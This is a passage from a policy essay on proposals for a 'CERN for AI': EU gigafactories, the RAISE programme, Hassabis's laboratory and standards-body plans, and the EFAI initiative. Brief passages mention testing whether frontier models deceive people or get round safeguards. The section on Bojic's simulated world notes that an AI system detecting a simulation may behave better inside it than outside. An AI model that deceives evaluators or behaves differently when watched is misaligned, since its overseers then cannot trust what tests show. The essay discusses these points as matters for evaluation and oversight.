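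The objection is strong if the purpose is independence. It matters less to Marta, who keeps her guaranteed hours even though Microsoft has rented the rest of the building. EuroHPC asks bidders for a plan to find more European customers over time, and a consortium that depends on two American tenants may struggle to carry out such a plan. European AI companies have supported the project but have similar worries. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 of them, calls gigafactories critical infrastructure.

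### CERN's host country

Every gigafactory must be in an EU member state, so Switzerland cannot have one. When Swissinfo asked in 2025 whether the Swiss could take part, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries. She said the reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland.

The Swiss communications ministry said it was open to cooperation but had held no concrete discussions about it. Ricardo Chavarriaga, who heads CAIRNE's Swiss office, thought the government should be more active, because Switzerland could offer research and companies in return for chips and a larger market. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, expected the decision to be political and feared that the EU might exclude Switzerland for geopolitical reasons, as it has excluded non-members from cyber security projects.

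The 2026 rules are more open to Switzerland than the spokeswoman's answer suggested. Switzerland is on EuroHPC's list of countries whose companies may join a consortium, though a European entity must lead it. The list is long and includes the United States, India and Brazil, and EuroHPC can still change it. Swiss researchers should also be able to use the EU's share of computing time while their country is associated with Horizon Europe. Swiss universities returned to that programme in January 2025, after several years of difficult relations between Switzerland and the EU. If those relations break down again, Swiss researchers could lose access to the machines. At CERN, by contrast, Switzerland is a founding member with a vote.

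### Deadlines and bids

An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for AI gigafactories, with possible sites in countries from Finland to Portugal, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In October 2026, EuroHPC extended the deadline for binding bids from 12 November to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC had not yet received any. Companies often submit large bids in the last few days, so the lack of bids at that point proves little by itself.

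On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of the month it gave bidders for the large sites until 30 December to prepare their offers, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported. One of those bidders is a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

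By early December 2026, gigafactories had a law and a budget for their first phase, but EuroHPC had not chosen any sites. The Commission still expects to name the winners in early 2027. Construction can take up to 18 months, so some sites may not open until late 2028, nearly four years after the Paris speeches and not much faster than CERN was founded.

### The phrase moves to science funding

In October 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented a strategy for AI in science. She said it reflected the "CERN of AI" approach that von der Leyen had announced in February, according to her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. The February announcement was about data centres, but the Commission was now applying the comparison to the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in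 Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI".

Officials have meanwhile used the phrase less for gigafactories. In the opening part of the 2026 regulation, the Council gives its reasons for supporting them without mentioning CERN. EuroHPC opened the competition with a press release, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), which does not mention CERN either. It describes gigafactories more accurately, as "advanced industrial AI facilities" led by industry.

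RAISE is a way of organising grants. The Commission asks for proposals on a subject, and groups of laboratories compete to form a network. The winners stay where they are and agree on a common research plan. According to the Slovenian government's *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, the members of the materials science network would aim to pool their talent and operate "as a virtual institute across Europe". This arrangement is much like the distributed institute that the Commission's science advisers recommended in 2024.

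The Commission launched RAISE as a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. That is about 7 per cent of what CERN receives in a year. The first two competitions, one for materials science and the other for agriculture and pollution, closed in April 2026. They offered €27.8 million and drew eleven proposals, according to Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-RAISE-2026-01-02* (2025). The 2027 programme includes projects on automated scientific discovery. There is also €30 million for doctoral training networks, according to Welcomeurope's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science*.

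Nearly all of this is for scientists who use AI. RAISE also has a part called "Science for AI", for research that improves AI itself. Marcus, Kersting and CLAIRE had wanted a CERN for AI to do that kind of research. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* gives its pilot budget as €17 million, only slightly more than ELLIS's proposed network won in 2020.

In the summer of 2026, while RAISE was still a pilot, the Commission invited leading scientists to apply for seats on an academic advisory board. In October it added a scheme for donations in kind, such as computing time, software and access to models. The first donors include Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the publisher Elsevier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests. The donations may be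 valuable to a laboratory with few chips, but a company can stop giving at any time.

### "Playing with words"

Hoos and Irgens, who now led CLAIRE under its new name, CAIRNE, criticised the Commission in a Science|Business article published between the October 2025 strategy and June 2026. They wrote that the Commission appeared to be "playing with words". They said it had taken an idea with wide support, changed its meaning and presented something else under the same name. They described RAISE's programme as largely a bundle of research calls, and wrote that neither it nor the gigafactories had anything of the CERN model.

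They supported this with six attributes that CAIRNE credits for CERN's success. The table shows how both programmes compared with these attributes in late 2026.

| Attribute of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| An international treaty provides legitimacy and stability | No. An EU regulation and contracts of about six and a half years | No. A pilot within existing EU programmes |
| Independence from companies, single countries and the Commission, with public funding only | No. Companies own and run the sites, and public bodies can block certain decisions | No. The Commission sets the topics, and companies donate resources |
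| A scientific and a political delegate from each member country | Political half only. The Commission and the paying countries sit on each site's public board | No. Academics advise but do not represent countries |
| Substantial, stable, long-term funding | Partly. Five years of purchases, with most of the money still uncertain | No. €107 million for a pilot |
| Talent, money and equipment in one place | Partly. Chips at up to seven sites, without resident researchers | No. Laboratories stay where they are |
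| Scientists visit and take home what they learn | Hardly. Users can work remotely | Partly. Networks and doctoral training |

Neither programme fully meets any of the six criteria, so Hoos and Irgens are right by their own test. The gigafactories differ most from CERN in their independence. Most gigafactory users will only have to pay for access, whereas a physicist who wants to use CERN's collider has to persuade other scientists that the experiment is worth doing.

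The hub that CLAIRE planned in 2018, however, would have failed this test on the treaty, because its legal form was not settled, and on independence, because some of its money would have come from industry. The six attributes also omit the requirements in CERN's treaty to publish results and to do no military work. Hoos and Irgens now write mainly about Europe's technological sovereignty, and a laboratory with that purpose might withhold some results.

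### In the Commission's defence

Gigafactories are a fair comparison with CERN on the narrow point of sharing the cost of a large machine. Eighteen EU countries have agreed to buy computing time together, more than the twelve that founded CERN. A scientist from a poor university will not have to pay to use the machines. Most of EuroHPC's academic users will also work on their own research questions and stay employed by their own institutions, as CERN's users do.

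Von der Leyen also acknowledged the main difference from CERN, telling her audience in Paris that companies would be fully involved, and "akin to" is a modest claim. The Commission could not have created a second CERN by itself, because that would require a treaty between governments. Hoos and Irgens seem to accept this, since they end by asking a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to create one.

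The best argument for the Commission's usage takes the two programmes together, with the gigafactories as the collider and RAISE as the community of scientists around it, but it needs a firmer link between the two. At CERN, the physicists and the accelerator belong to one plan that runs for decades, whereas a RAISE network that needed 50,000 chips for a month would have to apply for time on a machine built by a consortium with its own customers.

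Some earlier advocates of a CERN for AI welcomed the Paris announcement. DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, an article with four of the German research centre's experts, including Slusallek and Kersting, called the summit a milestone for European AI strategy and von der Leyen's message a strong signal. The experts were reacting to a promise of €200 billion, before anyone knew how little of it the EU would commit or on what terms.

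### A central hub for RAISE

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wanted to improve RAISE rather than reject the name. CFG argues that RAISE should become an independent institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes across Europe, each with a definite mission. The network could grow out of the current pilot. The hub would be new and would bring together people who work on AI itself, which RAISE now supports least.

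A hub would give RAISE the concentration that CAIRNE asks for, and also the independence if the Commission gave up control of the hub. It could cost less than CFG's earlier plan because it could use the gigafactories' chips instead of buying its own, but it would still cost far more than the pilot. Staff costs alone would come to €150 million a year for 300 employees, at the €500,000 per employee that CFG assumed in 2024.

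Choosing a site might be harder than finding the money. With seven gigafactories, at least seven countries can expect to have one, and RAISE's networks can include laboratories almost anywhere. A hub would be in one city, and Europe's governments have avoided choosing one since 2018. RAISE gained what it calls a hub on 15 October 2026, but EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a single place for researchers to find people, data, computing power and expertise. This hub is a gateway to information, not a place where people work.

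## 2025 and 2026: calls for a shared frontier or safety laboratory

The Commission applied the phrase to data centres and research grants, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still used it to mean an international laboratory. His support is unusual because his company owns some of the world's most capable models and might have to hand much of its work to such a laboratory.

### From AI safety to the last steps before AGI

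In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Hassabis compared the risks of AI to climate change in an interview with The Guardian. He wanted an international body like CERN and another like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He said governments should start with scientific reports. He hoped a "CERN for AI safety" would follow, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the IAEA.

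By April 2025 Demis Hassabis was calling for a CERN-style research hub for AGI, with an oversight body alongside it, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). When Perrigo (2025) asked him what kept him up at night, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he answered, without mentioning CERN, that it was international standards and cooperation on "the final steps of AGI", which he thought might be five to ten years away.

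He was more explicit at Davos in January 2026. A Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, and described "an international CERN equivalent for AI". The world's best minds would work there on the final steps to AGI, and philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what people want from it. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

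The proposal changed from a safety laboratory to a frontier laboratory. A safety laboratory can study companies' models while the companies keep developing them, but a frontier laboratory would have little point if five companies were also taking the final steps separately. His motive seems to have changed less, since he wanted the joint work to be slow and rigorous, and he told Bloomberg that scientific collaboration at this stage "was always my dream". He may have had the larger institution in mind in 2023 and asked for the smaller one because it was easier to get.

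### What Hassabis left open

At Davos, Hassabis did not specify a budget, site or voting rules for the laboratory, or say whether it would publish its models. A year earlier, Axios (2025) had reported that he had no specific plan for international cooperation, saying only that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all need to take part.

The largest gap is what Google would contribute. A DeepMind researcher who joined the laboratory would already know how to train Google's models, and the laboratory would probably want the models' weights too. CERN's founders never had to ask a company for comparable knowledge or technology.

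Timing is also a problem. A laboratory that took as long to set up as CERN did would open in late 2030, counting from the Davos interview. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

In June 2025 Hassabis said that cooperation had to be international because AI would affect every country, but that it looked difficult, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). At Davos he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. Wright commented that it was easy to support a pause on those terms, because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That is true, but governments could remind Hassabis of his statement if the terms are ever met.

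Miles Brundage, who also wants companies and countries to combine their work, admits that a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level". He considered founding an organisation that would have developed the idea and worked on the related problem of how sceptical outsiders can check that an AI system is safe without making it easier to steal.

### A standards body instead of a laboratory

In July 2026 Hassabis set out his most detailed plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to create a standards body like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The plan does not include a joint laboratory or mention CERN.

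Companies would let the body examine their frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Its testers would check whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Industry would probably pay most of the cost, and the body would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

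Hassabis now put inspection first, after putting it last in 2023. This makes political sense, because Washington can create a standards body by itself but would need the consent of rivals for a worldwide laboratory. Under this plan, however, companies would go on racing, and the testers would normally see a model only when it was nearly finished. Hausenloy and colleagues had wanted a single laboratory partly to avoid such late testing.

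The best-known appeals of 2026 to slow down frontier AI did not call for a joint laboratory either. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The "Manchester Compact", which Britain's prime minister proposed in November, covers human control, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

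### Satellites as a better model

Some people who want governments to build AGI together think CERN is the wrong model. Forethought has suggested Intelsat instead, a consortium that governments set up in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes in the AGI project.

Forethought's main reason for preferring Intelsat to CERN as a model is that people would use AGI mostly for commerce. Intelsat sold telephone and television links, whereas CERN doesn't sell its particle collisions. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. Intelsat also moved quickly, putting a satellite in orbit in April 1965, less than eight months after the first countries signed.

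Intelsat is a better guide than CERN to sharing profits and persuading a dominant country to join, but a worse guide to danger, because a thief could copy an AGI system's weights but not a satellite. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later set up its own network. A rival network did little harm in telecommunications, but advocates of a single AI laboratory most want to prevent a rival project.

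### A simulated world as the collider

Ljubisa Bojic, a communication scientist in Belgrade, used the phrase to mean safety research. In a 2024 article, *CERN for AI: A Necessity For Our Global Future*, he proposed an observatory that would ask language models about their values, survey people about theirs and compare the answers. He also wanted better recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media.

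In place of a collider, he proposes a detailed virtual world. Researchers would fill it with AI systems that had different personalities, backgrounds and goals, then watch how they interacted. Human overseers would control the inputs. Governments and international organisations would use the findings to write rules for AI.

This idea borrows a feature of CERN that most advocates overlook. Physicists build colliders to produce events they could not otherwise study closely. Similarly, a research team could, for example, give 1,000 simulated traders control of a simulated bank to see whether any commit fraud. Unlike protons in a collider, however, an AI system that detects the simulation may behave better inside it than outside. A virtual world could therefore reveal faults, but it would provide much weaker evidence that a system had none.

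### Who should own Europe's AI

Some people in Europe still favoured the older idea of an open research centre. Peter Pellegrini, who became Slovakia's president in June 2024, discussed it with the physicist Peter Chochula at an event held by ITAPA, a Slovak technology conference. Both supported an "AI CERN", a European hub whose equipment smaller organisations could use to test their ideas. They hoped it would make Europe less dependent on a few global companies.

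They suggested that Europe specialise in fields such as health and the environment, where it has rich digital data. Slovakia could offer steady electricity from its nuclear power stations. They expected disagreement over the site, and recommended that Europeans spend the next six to twelve months agreeing on a common goal. CLAIRE had similarly put off questions of organisation and funding in 2018.

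Cafein, a CERN system raised in the discussion, weakens the case for one big site. It trains models on hospital records while the records stay with their owners. In systems of this kind, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central computer, which combines them. If health data is Europe's main advantage, much of the computing could stay in hospitals, and the hub would need fewer chips and less Slovak electricity.

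The idea had support in Italy too. In June 2026, the Italian civic affairs blogger Michele Kettmaier gave the phrase its broadest meaning yet in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026). Kettmaier described a European CERN for AI as a "constituent act", a new European constitution in the form of infrastructure. It would settle who owns and governs AI, on what scale, and which communities benefit. In August, Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) reported that a Nobel laureate had proposed a European CERN for AI.

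Kettmaier starts from the physical needs of AI, which include power stations, mines, chip factories, water and fibre-optic cables. Kettmaier argues that AI also needs teachers, doctors, engineers and mayors, without whom computing power produces "only dependence", and that both kinds of resource should be federated. Local centres would serve their communities, regional ones would do what a town cannot afford, and Europe would share the largest facilities.

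These levels make some technical sense, since a town hall can run a modest model on a few chips but could not train a large one. But the plan has little in common with CERN, whose member states jointly govern only a shared laboratory. Kettmaier also says the project is not a new treaty, although CERN's independence rests on one. Without a treaty or some other law, it is hard to see how a town could stop a national government from closing its centre.

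### CERN's own AI model

On 15 October 2026 CERN itself signed a statement of intent with Mistral to develop a "Large Physics Model", an AI model for research at the collider. Its purpose is far narrower than those proposed for a "CERN for AI".

When protons collide, CERN's detectors record signals, and physicists have to work out which particles caused them. They currently use a chain of specialised programs, each of which passes its results to the next. CERN hopes that one model can learn to do the work of the whole chain. The partners will train it on billions of simulated collisions, in which the particles are already known, so the training algorithm can check every answer. The model should also flag unexpected signals and help physicists judge designs for future detectors. CERN expects an upgrade to produce ten times as many collisions from about 2030.

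The agreement between CERN and Mistral creates no new institution. Constantin (2026) noted in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* that the partners had disclosed no budget. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the results should serve the whole physics community "and be shared", which is in keeping with CERN's duty to publish under its treaty. The treaty also limits CERN to nuclear research and closely related work, so CERN could hardly become a general AI laboratory unless its member states changed the treaty.

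### Seven governments plan a frontier laboratory

On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started with the Commission. They will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory for "sovereign" AI, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI comes closer to a shared frontier laboratory than most projects that use the name "CERN for AI", though the opening of the announcement does not mention CERN.

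The laboratory will work on frontier models, so that Europe relies less on American and Chinese suppliers. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that it will be a non-profit body and that private backers have committed €800 million over five years.

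The table puts the five questions from the start to EFAI, to the laboratory Hassabis described at Davos and to the Slovak proposal.

| | Hassabis at Davos | Pellegrini and Chochula | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The final steps to AGI | Open AI that benefits the public | Frontier models that make Europe less dependent |
| Members | The best minds in the world | European countries | Seven EU countries, the Commission and private investors |
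| Site or network | Not stated | One hub, wherever governments can agree | One laboratory |
| What it owns | Not stated | Infrastructure that outsiders can use | It uses public computing time, so it need not own a large data centre |
| Open results | Not stated | Broad access, with rules on security and sharing | Non-profit status does not settle this |

EFAI is the least ambitious of the three and the only one with money. The private commitments come to €160 million a year, about an eighth of what CERN's member states contribute. At early 2026 costs, five years of this money would pay for a few leading systems at most. The public computing time will help, but not by much. Even if Germany lent the laboratory all of JUPITER, the country's most powerful supercomputer, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than five months, and JUPITER's other users would have to wait.

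Hoos and Irgens had asked for a coalition of willing countries, and EFAI is such a coalition. But private backers supply most of its money, and CAIRNE says a CERN for AI should have only public funding. Those backers may want the laboratory to sell access to its best models. Marta would want it to publish those models' weights, so that her group in Lisbon could study them even though Portugal is not one of the seven founders.
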